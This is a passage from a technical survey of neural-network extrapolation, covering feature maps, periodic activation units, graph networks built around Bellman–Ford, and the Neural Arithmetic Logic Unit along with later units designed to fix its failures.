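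A feature map can also lead a learner to the wrong law. On the x² data, taking the logarithm of y but not of x assumes an exponential. Linear regression then missed x² by more than 9,999%. Its predictions came within 13.5% of 4^(x−1), the exponential that nearly coincides with x² on the training range, so the large error came from the wrong assumption rather than from poor extrapolation.

The error inside the training range also does not reveal whether a map is slightly wrong. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on a target with two inputs that repeats every 2π in each, training on one period and testing on another. When they supplied sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low, the typical training error was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 from the correct map. On the test period, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and still 0.008 with the correct one. Predicting the average everywhere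 would have given an error of 0.369.

Supplying the correct sines and cosines for only some of the inputs can produce larger errors than supplying none. With four interacting inputs, the error was 0.35 with no sines and cosines supplied, between 0.50 and 0.60 with the correct ones supplied for one, two or three inputs, and 0.009 with them supplied for all four.

### Periodic units

Instead of transforming the inputs, one can put a repeating function inside the network. Ziyin and colleagues' activation function σ(z) = z + sin²(z) does this, and two such units are enough to compute a sine exactly. Set z = x/2 + π/4 and add the outputs for z and −z. The linear parts cancel, and what remains is

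σ(z) + σ(−z) = 2 sin²(z) = 1 − cos(2z) = 1 + sin x

Subtracting 1 gives sin x at every input. The user no longer has to know the frequency in advance, because it depends on an adjustable weight, here the ½ in front of x. But training now has to find that weight precisely. With 0.49 in place of 0.5, the frequency is 2% too low. The difference is hard to notice near zero, but by x = 157, about 25 periods out, the prediction has its peaks where the true function has its troughs.

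Xu and colleagues tried plain cosine units on cosine targets and had the same difficulty finding the right weights. The networks were so hard to train with many inputs that Xu and colleagues used only one or two, and they reported only networks whose training error fell below a cut-off. The training data ranged from −100 to 100, or 200 periods of the target. A long range makes a frequency error visible in the training loss, but it also makes that loss a bumpy function of the frequency, which gradient descent handles badly.

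They concluded that, in general, a network extrapolates well when its activation function resembles the target. Tanh networks, for instance, could extrapolate tanh targets but not the others. The tanh test was easy, however. The training inputs again ran from −100 to 100 and the test inputs to 200, and tanh is almost perfectly flat beyond 3, so with one input the network only had to remain flat.

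### Building the function into the architecture

The same idea applies to calculations with several steps. Consider the shortest route between two towns on a map. Mathematicians call the map a graph, the towns nodes and the roads edges, and each edge has a length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest routes by giving each node a provisional distance from the start and updating it in rounds:

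new distance of u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance of v + length of the road from v to u)

If u has two neighbours, at distances 3 and 5 from the start, and the roads from them to u have lengths 4 and 1, the candidate distances for u are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6. u takes the smaller value, 6.

A graph neural network works in similar rounds. In each round, the same small MLP processes every neighbour of a node together with the connecting edge, and the network combines the results into a new value for the node. Usually the network adds the results, so the MLPs have to approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear, and they are unreliable outside the training range. If the network takes the minimum instead, the MLP only has to learn "distance plus length", which is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions.

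Xu and colleagues call this match linear algorithmic alignment. They hypothesize that a network can extrapolate a task if the designer builds in the nonlinear steps and leaves only linear ones for the MLPs to learn. They trained networks on 10,000 graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths between 1 and 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths up to 10. The network that took minimums extrapolated well, but the one that took sums did not. Their performance differed much less inside the training range, so an ordinary held-out test would give little reason to prefer the better design.

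Even the better design had higher error when the training graphs had very few or very many edges than when they had a moderate number. Xu and colleagues suggest that extreme graphs probably allow degenerate solutions, but they did not examine the networks to check.

The hypothesis also applies to feature maps. Taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line, which leaves only a linear step to learn. It applies too to the NALU, an arithmetic layer built by Trask and colleagues that multiplies by adding logarithms. In each case, the designer has to know or guess the nonlinear part of the law. The experiments show that gradient descent can then find the linear part, which is a much smaller achievement than finding the whole law.

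### Three causes of failure

A network can fail to learn a law for three reasons: no setting of its weights computes the law, the data fit other laws equally well, or training ends at the wrong weights. The error alone doesn't identify the cause, but each cause has its own test.

*The network cannot represent the law.* To test for this, try to write down an exact solution, a setting of the weights that computes the law itself at every input. For the absolute value, two ReLU units are enough:

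|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

No ReLU network can represent x² exactly, because its output becomes linear for large enough inputs. Rocha and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the main reason networks fail to extrapolate. They argue that if the cause were too little data or poor training, networks would fail on all kinds of targets. In their account, networks succeed when they can represent the law exactly and the data show enough of it, and fail when they can't represent it.

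This explains what happens at very large inputs, but it is a weaker explanation over the limited ranges that most experiments test. The 100-unit network of the previous section follows x² closely up to 100. A tanh network cannot compute the identity function exactly, but it can come close. If x passes through one tanh unit per layer, and is multiplied by 0.0001 on the way in and by 10,000 on the way out, the result is within 1% of x from −1,000 to 1,000. Trask's tanh networks could have had these weights but had an error of 98.7%, so the limits of tanh do not explain their failure over the range of that test.

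*The data do not determine the law.* The test is to look for a second function that the network can compute and that fits every training example but continues differently beyond them. For the sawtooth wave of Rocha and colleagues, the training data cover only three of the fifty teeth, so a function that goes straight after the third tooth fits them equally well. An experimenter can confirm the diagnosis by adding data from the missing region and checking that the error there disappears.

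Another graph experiment by Xu and colleagues shows the same problem. The task was to find the largest number of edges at any node. The network had the maximum operation built in, and it extrapolated well after training on varied graphs. Its errors were higher when every training graph had exactly four edges at every node, which made the constant answer 4 always right during training.

Data from a limited range never determine the function a large ReLU network computes. Even when the data include both arms of |x|, the function could bend again at x = 5, far outside the data, without increasing the training loss. Rocha and colleagues assume that the network extends its outermost pieces. This assumption about the inductive bias of training is fairly safe, because Xu and colleagues measured straight continuations.

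*Training does not reach the law.* This can happen even when an exact solution exists and the data would be enough for a learner looking for it. To find out why, researchers can set the weights to the exact solution by hand and compare its training loss with that of the trained network. If the trained network's loss is clearly higher, the optimiser got stuck. If the two losses are about equal, gradient descent found a different fit, and only its inductive bias can explain why. Repeating the training from many random starts shows how often each outcome occurs.

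The ReLU networks in the identity test could represent the identity exactly: the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the other layers pass both values on, and the output is their difference. The training data included numbers on both sides of zero, and networks without an activation function learned the identity almost perfectly from the same data. The ReLU networks still had an average error of 16.7%. ReLU networks can also represent the sum of absolute values exactly, but they extrapolated it only under some settings. Both results are evidence against the claim that networks extrapolate a law whenever they can represent it.

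Aguilar and colleagues tested this cause more directly. They gave an MLP sines and cosines with adjustable frequencies, so that training could in principle find the correct ones. They trained it on 4,096 examples of a repeating target and tested it on another period. With one input, the average error over 100 random starts was 0.736, compared with 0.949 for an MLP on the raw input and 0.004 for one with the correct frequency built in. The error with adjustable frequencies had a standard deviation of 0.492 across starts, so some starts probably came much closer to the correct frequency than others.

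They found the same in networks that process sequences, including a transformer. The task was to label each position in a sequence by its place in a repeating cycle. With the correct frequency built into the description of each position, the error beyond the training length was at most about 0.2%. The seven alternatives, three of which had learnable frequencies, all had errors of at least about 5.5%.

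Aguilar and colleagues conclude that gradient descent does not reliably select the right law even when the network can express it. Their experiment with the wrong frequency suggests that this can happen without the optimiser getting stuck. An MLP on top of features whose frequency is 10% off can compensate for the error inside the training range, so the training loss is nearly the same as it would be with the right frequency. Both the data and the training method contribute to the failure, because the data provide little signal for correcting the frequency and gradient descent does not favour the one that would give the simplest law.

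### Larger networks and more inputs

Small synthetic tests are good at isolating causes because the experimenter knows the true law, can measure the error at any distance from the training data, and can change one ingredient while holding the rest fixed. A single clear failure also refutes any claim that training always finds the short law. But a test with one input does not show how often large networks fail on practical tasks, and its results are a poor guide to functions with many inputs in at least three respects.

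A network given the right functions still needs enough training data. Aguilar and colleagues gave MLPs the correct sines and cosines for targets in which all the inputs interact, then varied the number of training examples. With four inputs, training on 81 examples gave worse predictions than always guessing the target's average value, while 256 examples were enough to explain about two thirds of its variation and 625 were enough to explain 98.8%. With eight inputs, even 65,536 examples were only enough to explain 86%. The threshold was roughly 4^d examples for d inputs. Targets that combined fewer of the inputs at a time were easier. Supplying the right functions therefore solves the problem with far fewer examples on a one-dimensional curve than on a law with many interacting variables.

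The form of the failure can also change. Kang and colleagues observed the drift towards a constant mentioned in the previous section in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images (*Deep neural networks tend to extrapolate predictably*). They found it in both convolutional networks and transformers, and under three loss functions. For a network trained with squared error, the constant is close to the average of the training targets. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, it is close to the proportion of training examples in each class.

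For x² between −3 and 3, the corresponding constant would be 3. The GELU network of the previous section, trained on that target, returned about 1,100 at x = 200. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to network design. A classifier outputs probabilities, which cannot grow, and normalisation layers keep its internal values bounded. A very unfamiliar image may also activate the learned features so weakly that the output depends mostly on the fixed terms added in each layer. None of these limits applies to a plain regression network with one input.

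Predicting a constant outside the training range usually produces less extreme errors than extrapolating along a straight line, but it doesn't reflect the underlying law any better. Rocha and colleagues consider it more dangerous in some ways, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

All the MLPs in these experiments started from random weights, but many networks now in use are pretrained on large collections of other data. Aguilar and colleagues also tested one of these, TimesFM, which forecasts time series. It continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%, without any feature map or further training. But it had not identified the law from the data. When they gave it values from the degree-9 polynomial that nearly coincides with the sine between −π and π, it forecast a sine again. Its predictions were within 9.5% of the sine but differed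 from the polynomial by 99.8%.

Pretraining of this kind biases a model toward familiar patterns, which helps when the law is familiar. It didn't help TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. TabPFN extrapolated the sine from the raw values of x with an error of 226.2%, worse than the MLP that started from random weights.

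## The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit: design and first results

Because purely linear networks had succeeded on the identity function, Trask and colleagues decided to keep numbers in linear units and allow only a few operations on them. In their design, a single unit holds a number as a plain value, such as 300 for three hundred, with no nonlinear activation function applied, whereas an ordinary network usually spreads a number over many units. The next layer can add, subtract, multiply or divide these values, depending on its weights. They called this layer the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), after the arithmetic logic unit in a computer processor.

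### Addition with restricted weights

A plain linear layer can already add and subtract. For n inputs, it computes

a = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and everything else at zero, the layer computes x₁ − x₂. But it can just as easily compute 0.97x₁ − 1.02x₂ + 0.05, which may be hard to distinguish from x₁ − x₂ on a narrow range. Scaling errors also compound across layers. Ten layers that each multiply their input by 1.05 increase it by 63%.

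The first half of the NALU, the neural accumulator (NAC), therefore has no constant term, and its weights lie between −1 and 1, with a bias towards −1, 0 and 1. A strict rule allowing only those three values would make training hard, because gradient descent has to move weights in small steps. Trask and colleagues instead compute each weight from two unrestricted parameters:

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

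a = Wx

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each output, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts Ŵ and M̂. The tanh factor sets the sign of a weight, and the sigmoid factor switches the input on or off.

If both parameters are far from zero, the weight is close to −1, 0 or 1. When M̂ is far below zero, the sigmoid is almost 0, and so is the weight, whatever Ŵ is. When M̂ is far above zero, the weight is close to 1 for a large positive Ŵ and close to −1 for a large negative one. Both tanh and the sigmoid are nearly flat far from zero, so a weight that gets close to one of these three values tends to stay there. For example, raising Ŵ from 0 to 0.1 changes tanh(Ŵ) by 0.1, but raising it from 3 to 3.1 changes it by only 0.0009.

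The formula is flat near −1, 0 and 1, which helps keep weights at those values but doesn't pull other weights toward them. If a weight of 0.7 fits the training data best, nothing in the formula stops training from settling on it. In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen (2020) found experimentally that the formula does not create the desired bias toward those three values.

### Multiplication through logarithms

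The second half of the NALU relies on the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It takes the logarithm of each input, forms a weighted sum with the same weights W, and undoes the logarithm at the end:

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

The small constant ε prevents the logarithm of zero. With two inputs, and ε small enough to ignore, the formula becomes

m = |x₁|^w₁ · |x₂|^w₂

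A weight of 1 multiplies by an input, a weight of −1 divides by it, and a weight of ½ multiplies by its square root. A weight of 0 turns the input into a factor of 1, which has no effect. In *Product Units*, Durbin and Rumelhart (1989) proposed units that raise each input to an adjustable power and multiply the results, long before the NALU. Simon points out in *multiplicative neural nets* that a network of such units is basically an ordinary network with a different choice of nonlinear function. Logarithms and exponentials are the right choice for multiplication.

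The absolute value in the formula discards the signs of the inputs, so for −3 and 4 the multiplicative path can return 12 but never −12.

A gate g, a number between 0 and 1 for each output, then mixes the two paths:

g = σ(Gx)

y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m

The output is the sum when g is close to 1 and the product when g is close to 0. G is another table of adjustable weights.

Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4 and both weights in W are 1. The additive path gives 3 + 4 = 7. On the multiplicative path, the logarithms are 1.099 and 1.386, their sum is 2.485, and exp(2.485) is 12. If both weights in G are −1, the gate is σ(−7), or about 0.0009, and the output is 11.995. For larger positive inputs, the gate moves closer to 0 and the error shrinks toward 0.

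But the gate depends on the inputs, so it can switch paths outside the training range. With the same weights and the inputs −3 and −4, the gate becomes σ(7), or 0.9991, so the unit adds the inputs and returns −6.98 instead of their product, 12.

### When the weights are slightly wrong

Tanh and sigmoid reach their limits only at infinity, so a trained weight is never exactly 1, except through rounding. The table shows what happens if both weights are 0.98.

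| Inputs | Weights | Additive path | Multiplicative path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.98 | 6.86 | 11.42 |
| 300 and 400 | 1 | 700 | 120,000 |
| 300 and 400 | 0.98 | 686 | 94,972 |

The sum is 2% too low in both cases, although the absolute error grows from 0.14 to 14. The product goes from 4.8% too low to 20.9% too low. For positive inputs and equal weights w, the multiplicative path returns the true product multiplied by

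(x₁x₂)^(w − 1)

so its relative error depends on the size of the product. If both training inputs lie between 1 and 2, weights of 0.98 never cause an error above 2.7%. The error keeps growing as the inputs move away from that range.

Quotients are less sensitive to this. Weights of 0.98 and −0.98 give 0.754 for both 3/4 and 300/400, because the result depends only on the ratio. An input that the unit should ignore can also cause error. If its weight is 0.02 instead of 0 and its value is 400, the product is 12.7% too high.

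More training would reduce these errors, but the flat curves that hold a weight near 1 also slow the last part of its approach. For example, a weight of 0.98 can come from Ŵ = 2.65 and M̂ = 4.60. At that point, plain gradient descent moves the weight about 2,000 times more slowly than it would move an ordinary weight with the same learning rate.

### Tests on sums, products and quotients

In the "static" tests, each input was a list of 100 numbers. Trask and colleagues picked two sections of the list at random, kept them fixed, and called their sums a and b. The network had to learn one of six functions of these sums from examples, without being told which entries belonged to which section. The NALU model used two NALUs in a row, so that the first could form the sums and the second could combine them. Trask and colleagues compared it with MLPs that had one hidden layer. All models had two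 hidden units, the minimum the task requires. In every extrapolation example, at least one of a, b and the answer was larger than anything in training.

Scores are mean squared errors, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. ReLU6, a version of ReLU that stops rising at 6, was the main comparison because it had the best median score on held-out data. The column for the best ordinary network shows, for each target, the lowest score among nine MLPs, one of which had no activation function.

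| Target | ReLU6 | Best ordinary network | Accumulator | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a − b | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 10.1 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| a / b | 37.2 | 16.2 | 61.3 | 0.7 |
| a² | 47.0 | 8.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| √a | 10.3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

On addition, the gap between 42.6 and 0.0 is due more to ReLU6 than to the NALU, because a ReLU6 network has to level off, as a tanh network does. Plain ReLU networks and networks with no activation function also scored 0.0. A conference reviewer had asked Trask and colleagues to include in these experiments the activation functions that did well on the identity function.

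The NALU's advantage on multiplication is much more convincing. Because the scale uses squared errors, the best ordinary network's score of 5.0 corresponds to a typical error 22% as large as an untrained network's. The accumulator scored 33.3 because it computes only weighted sums, which cannot multiply two varying numbers.

The results for squares and square roots show that the NALU's weights need not end up at −1, 0 or 1. Squaring is possible with those values if the first NALU outputs two copies of *a* and the second multiplies them. A square root needs a total power of ½, which weights of −1, 0 and 1 cannot produce.

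Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, criticise the scale because it measures networks against an untrained one, which usually does very badly, and so makes every trained network look better than it is. The scale also doesn't show how close a network is to a perfect solution. They left the original experiment out of their comparison of set-ups because it was described in too little detail.

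The "recurrent" tests required extrapolating much further. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state after each. In these tests, each item was a list of ten numbers, and the network had to add up the relevant entries over the whole sequence before combining the totals. Trask and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 10 items and tested them on sequences of 1,000, where the totals are about a hundred times larger.

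The ordinary networks solved all the tasks at length 10. At length 1,000, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a standard recurrent design, scored 96.1 on addition and 98.2 on multiplication, hardly better than an untrained network. A recurrent ReLU network scored 85.5 and 97.9. The NALU scored 0.0 on both. Its published scores for squares and square roots are also 0.0, but the raw errors in the appendix give scores of 0.8 and 0.5, which correspond to typical errors about 9% and 7% as large as an untrained network's.

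Both the accumulator and the NALU failed completely at division at length 1,000, with scores above 999. Trask and colleagues found that these models underestimated the denominator. Small errors matter most when the denominator is small. For example, 5/0.02 is 250, but 5/0.01 is 500. The LSTM scored 95.6 on division, far better than the NALU, but it had not learned to divide either. The ordinary networks generally kept their predictions within a fixed range, which limited their errors.

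### Images, number words and programs

Trask and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to extract the numbers it needed from images, instead of receiving them among its inputs as in these tests. They showed it a series of ten handwritten digits and trained it to output how many times each digit had appeared. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, processed each image, and a recurrent layer kept the counts. The training data contained no labels for individual images.

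On series of 1,000 images, the mean absolute error was 198.5 for the LSTM, 3.32 for the accumulator and 4.18 for the NALU. The absolute sizes of these errors are doubtful, because the square root of the LSTM's mean squared error in the appendix is only 141, and the mean absolute error cannot exceed that. By either measure, though, the accumulator's error was less than 2% of the LSTM's. Two other recurrent networks, the GRU and one with tanh units, had almost exactly the same error as the LSTM, as expected if all three had bounded outputs that stayed near the counts for ten images.

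The harder version gave the network only the sum of the digits as a training target. On sequences of 1,000 images, the error was 8,811.6 for the LSTM, 57.3 for the accumulator and 248.9 for the NALU. When Trask and colleagues tested the networks on single images, the accumulator model identified 97.6% of the digits correctly and the NALU model 77.7%. The NALU can do everything the accumulator can, so its additional operations must have made it harder to train on a task that only needs addition.

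Another task was to translate number words, such as "five hundred and fifteen", into numbers from 0 to 1,000. The training set had only 169 examples and included every word at least once. An LSTM processed the words, and a final layer turned its output into a number. On 631 new expressions, the average error was 29.4 with an ordinary linear layer, 114.3 with an accumulator and 0.41 with a NALU. Each result is from the model that did best on validation data across two layer sizes, two learning rates and ten random starts.

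The NALU model's output after each word was often a sensible running total. For "three hundred and thirty four", it output 3.05, 299.9, 301.3 and 330.1 before reaching 334. The model also returned 106.1 for "twenty seven and eighty", a kind of expression that was not in the training data. This is good generalization to new combinations of words, but the numbers stayed within the training range. Mistry and colleagues doubt that the NALU was doing arithmetic here. Its inputs were the internal values of an LSTM, so it may have had to decode numbers from them as well.

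An LSTM can also set the NALU's weights at every step. Trask and colleagues used this setup to evaluate short computer programs with additions, subtractions and "if" statements. They trained the models on two-digit numbers and tested them on three- and four-digit numbers. All the models solved the training task, but only the NALU model extrapolated.

The accumulator was less successful inside a game-playing agent. The agent had to reach a red square on a small grid at an exact time, which it received as a number. During training, this time was between 5 and 12 steps. An agent without the accumulator arrived at step 12 when the instruction gave a later time. An agent with the accumulator did well up to 19 steps but never arrived when the time was beyond 20. Trask and colleagues suspect that this agent partly relied on its LSTM to represent the number, since the LSTM received the instruction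 directly as well as through the accumulator.

The last experiment tested parity prediction from images of digits, not extrapolation. Replacing the final linear layer of an existing network with an accumulator raised accuracy from 88.1% to 93.1%. Removing only the constant term from the linear layer raised it to 91.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on the accumulator's special weights.

### Selecting among built-in operations

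The designers of the NALU supplied the nonlinear step, multiplication, just as a designer does with a feature map. Training selects whether to use each input and in which direction, and the gate selects between the additive and multiplicative paths. Mistry and colleagues describe the weights and the gate as selectors of operations. Trask and colleagues present the unit as an example of a general strategy of giving a model biases suited to a target class of functions. They do not expect the unit to be perfect for every task.

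Selecting the right weights and gate values can still be hard. For one output and 100 inputs, three possible values for each weight and two for the gate give about 10^48 combinations. In the static tests, gradient descent found which entries to add and which operation to apply to the sums from examples alone. It could not have found a law such as sin x, because a NALU has no exact solution for it.

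These results therefore support only a narrow version of the short-law claim, because training found the short law after people had chosen an architecture that could express it briefly. In the NALU's weights, a few selections specify the product a × b completely. No ReLU network can represent it exactly, just as none can represent x² exactly.

The unit can represent an exact solution for the operations it includes, which removes one of the three causes of failure, but training is not guaranteed to find that solution. The unit failed at recurrent division even though an exact solution exists. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, found that even the simple tasks could take many random starts to solve.

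## Replications of the NALU and the units built to repair it

Two students at the Technical University of Denmark, Raja Shan Zaker Kreen and William Frisch Møller, first showed Madsen and Johansen that the NALU did not reliably reach a solution. In a 2019 study of 4,800 training runs, Madsen and Johansen then measured how often it did.

Madsen and Johansen used a fully specified version of the original static task, in which a network combines the sums of two sections of a list. In their version, the sections overlapped. By default, the numbers ranged from 1 to 2 in training and from 2 to 6 in the test. Madsen and Johansen varied the operation, the make-up of the lists, the training range and the number of hidden units, and repeated each setting from 50 or 100 random starts.

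### Counting exact solutions

Earlier work had compared units by their mean squared error, but a few failed runs can dominate that average, and it does not show whether a network has found the operation or only a good approximation to it. Madsen and Johansen therefore counted successful runs. A run succeeds if its error on the test range is lower than that of a nearly perfect network, which performs the operation exactly but forms the two sums with weights that are each off by 0.00001. In the multiplication task, where the products average about 10,000, this criterion allows a typical error of about 0.4 if the weights on the chosen numbers are all slightly too low and the others slightly too high.

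The table gives the share of 100 random starts that succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is for networks without a gate, where the designer chose the additive or the multiplicative path in advance.

| Operation | Full NALU | Correct path, no gate |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 14% (9–22%) | 100% (96–100%) |
| a − b | 14% (9–22%) | 100% (96–100%) |
| a × b | 0% (0–4%) | 31% (23–41%) |
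| a / b | 0% (0–4%) | 0% (0–4%) |

Without the gate, 31 of 100 runs on multiplication reached the exact solution. All 100 used the same architecture and the same kind of data, so whether gradient descent found the solution depended on chance.

The result for division seems to contradict Trask and colleagues, whose NALU had a nearly perfect score of 0.7 on that task. In a second paper, from 2020, Madsen and Johansen attribute the difference to the way errors were scaled. Each score is relative to the error of an untrained network, which does worse on larger numbers, so extrapolation errors look small. The original NALU scored poorly on division inside the training range, whereas a network that had learned to divide would do well both inside and outside it.

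### Weights that stop short of whole numbers

The NALU's weight formula, tanh(Ŵ)·σ(M̂), does not pull weights towards whole numbers. Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020) show in *iNALU* how much this can harm extrapolation. They trained their improved NALU to add two sums. After ten passes through the data, the squared error was 0.0006 on the training range and about 4 × 10¹¹ outside it. Five more passes lowered the error on the training range to 0.00008 but raised the error outside it to about 9 × 10¹⁴.

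An error of that size, about 30 million before squaring, can only have come from the multiplicative path, because the sums were at most a few hundred, so the gate had not shut that path off completely. When Schlör and colleagues instead added a penalty for those last five passes, the error fell to about 10⁻¹³ on the training range and 10⁻¹¹ outside it. The exact solution therefore fitted the training data far better than the approximation did, but gradient descent was not moving toward it without the penalty.

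Their penalty acts on the raw parameters behind the weights and the gate. For each parameter w it adds

max(1 − |w|/20, 0)

to the loss, which pushes w away from zero until it reaches 20 or −20. At that distance tanh and the sigmoid are within about a billionth of their limits.

Madsen and Johansen chose a simpler repair for the additive path, the neural addition unit (NAU). It drops tanh and the sigmoid and uses an ordinary weight W, which the training program clips to the range from −1 to 1 after each step. The output is still the weighted sum Wx. A penalty on each weight supplies the missing pull:

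min(|W|, 1 − |W|)

This penalty is zero at weights of −1, 0 and 1 and largest halfway between them. It is 0.3 for a weight of 0.7 and 0.02 for a weight of 0.98. It pushes both weights towards the nearest whole number with equal strength, whereas the NALU's formula slows a weight down as it gets close.

The penalty can also push a weight to the wrong whole number. If the correct value is 1 and the weight is still at 0.4, the penalty pushes it towards 0. Madsen and Johansen therefore leave the penalty off at first and then raise it gradually. For multiplication, they train for five million steps, starting the penalty after one million and reaching full strength after two million.

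The NAU and the NALU's accumulator both succeeded in all 100 runs on addition and all 100 on subtraction. A plain linear network, which can also subtract exactly, met the strict criterion on subtraction in only 7% of runs. The NAU's main gains over the accumulator were speed and weights closer to whole numbers. On addition, the accumulator's worst weight was typically 0.23 away from a whole number, even in successful runs. Runs can succeed with such weights because a number that belongs to only one of the two sections needs a total weight of 1, which the two hidden units can split as 0.77 and 0.23. This split still allows exact addition, but multiplying the two sums exactly requires whole-number weights.

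### Multiplying without logarithms

For products, Madsen and Johansen abandoned logarithms altogether. Their neural multiplication unit (NMU) multiplies one factor for each input:

y = (W₁x₁ + 1 − W₁) · (W₂x₂ + 1 − W₂) · …

Each weight lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 multiplies the product by the input, while a weight of 0 multiplies it by 1, so the input has no effect. Negative inputs keep their signs, so −3 and 4 give −12 when both weights are 1.

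The formula also reduces the error that slightly wrong weights cause on large inputs. With weights of 0.98, the NMU returns 294.02 × 392.02, or about 115,262, for 300 × 400. That is 3.9% too low, compared with 20.9% for the NALU. For large inputs, each factor is close to 0.98 times the input, so the relative error settles at about 4% instead of growing with the inputs.

Inputs that the unit should ignore can cause larger errors in the NMU than in the NALU. If such an input is 400 and its weight is 0.02 instead of 0, the NALU's product is 12.7% too high, but the NMU's is about nine times the correct value. This fits an experiment in which Madsen and Johansen removed the penalty. The NMU still learned to multiply with two hidden units, both of which the product needs, but it failed immediately with more hidden units, some of which it had to ignore.

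With the penalty, the NMU succeeded on multiplication in 98% of runs (93–99%), compared with 31% for the NALU's multiplicative path. Madsen and Johansen also tested a version of that path that kept the logarithms but restricted the weights to between 0 and 1, so that it could not divide. This version succeeded in all 100 runs, so dropping logarithms did not account for all of the NMU's gain. With many more hidden units, only the NMU remained reliable.

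They also trained the NMU to multiply handwritten digits, with a convolutional network to read each image. After training on pairs of digits, it extrapolated to sequences of up to 20. But the two networks sometimes agreed on an unintended code, in which the image network output 81 for a nine and the NMU used a weight of 0.1:

0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9

The same trick works for every digit d if the image network outputs 10d − 9. The products are then correct, although neither part of the network has the intended values. Madsen and Johansen added another penalty to prevent this.

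### Restoring the sign

The NMU cannot divide, so other researchers kept the logarithms and looked for ways to recover the signs. The iNALU computes the size of the product as before and multiplies it by a separate sign factor for each input:

sign(x)·|W| + 1 − |W|

This factor is the sign of the input if the weight is 1 or −1, and 1 if the weight is 0. For weights in between, the correction also shrinks the output when the input is negative. A weight of 0.98 gives a factor of −0.96, and a weight of 0.5 gives zero. The correction therefore makes it even more important for the weights to reach whole numbers.

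Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020), in *Neural Power Units*, get the sign from complex numbers. Since e^(iπ) = −1, the complex logarithm of −3 is log 3 + iπ. Multiplying it by a weight w and taking the exponential gives 3^w·e^(iπw), whose real part is 3^w·cos(πw). For w = 1 this is −3, and for w = −1 it is −1/3. The simpler version of their neural power unit (NPU), called the RealNPU, applies this to several inputs at once:

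y = exp(Σ wᵢ log rᵢ) · cos(π Σ wᵢkᵢ)

rᵢ = gᵢ(|xᵢ| + ε) + 1 − gᵢ

Here ε is a tiny constant, and kᵢ equals gᵢ for a negative input and 0 otherwise. The relevance gate gᵢ is an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that replaces an irrelevant input with 1, as the NMU does. Without the gate, an irrelevant input that is always close to zero and has a positive weight would make the whole product close to zero, whatever the other weights were. The gradient would then contain almost no information about those other weights.

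The full NPU gives each weight an imaginary part vᵢ as well:

y = exp(Σ (wᵢ log rᵢ − πvᵢkᵢ)) · cos(Σ (vᵢ log rᵢ + πwᵢkᵢ))

Multiplication and division don't need the imaginary parts, which should be zero by the end of training. Heim and colleagues suggest that these extra parameters help training get around flat regions.

In their version of the task with lists of 100 numbers, the network had to output the reciprocal of one sum. The median squared error over ten runs was about 10⁻⁷ for the NPU, 530 for the NALU and more than 10¹⁷ for an NPU without the relevance gate. On multiplication, the NMU had a lower error than the NPU (1.7 against 4.3).

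The NPU can also use fractional powers. Heim and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the infection rate was proportional to I^0.5·S^0.5, where I is the number of infectious people and S the number still susceptible, and trained networks on 40 points in time. Most RealNPU runs failed to converge, but the best one found the right form, with powers of 0.62 for I and 0.57 for S. If both numbers rose tenfold, its infection rate would rise 15.5-fold instead of tenfold. A penalty that favours whole-number powers cannot correct this error, because the true powers are not whole numbers.

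### Gates and starting weights

The NALU's gate selects between addition and multiplication, and Madsen and Johansen found that its selection was close to random. In their experiment, both paths improved early in training, and then the gate converged to one of them largely regardless of the task. This convergence is hard to reverse, because at a gate value of 0.999 the multiplicative path receives only a thousandth of its usual gradient.

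Replacing the NALU's two paths with the NAU and the NMU did not solve the gating problem. With an accumulator in the first layer and a gated unit in the second, the original NALU succeeded on 24% of multiplication runs and 34% of addition runs. The version with the NAU and the NMU succeeded on 62% and 37%. The problem also grows with the number of outputs, because each output has its own gate. If ten gates each had a 50% chance of choosing correctly, all ten would be right in about one run in a thousand.

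In the iNALU, Schlör and colleagues made the gate a single learned value that stays the same for every input, so the signs of the inputs can no longer switch the operation. They also gave the two paths separate weights, because shared weights can receive contradictory corrections. When the task is to multiply two numbers below −1, for example, the multiplicative path needs weights of 1, but the additive path needs negative weights to produce a positive answer.

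Madsen and Johansen removed the gate, so the designer decides which layers add and which multiply. This makes training much more reliable, but it also removes part of the original problem. The fair comparison for the NMU's 98% success rate is therefore the ungated path's 31%, not the full NALU's 0%.

The NALU is also sensitive to its starting weights. To avoid favouring addition over subtraction, Ŵ has to start with positive and negative values equally often. But this makes the average gradient for M̂ zero at the start, because that gradient contains the factor tanh(Ŵ). In the multiplicative path, the average output at the start is always above 1, and its spread depends on inputs that the designer may not know in advance.

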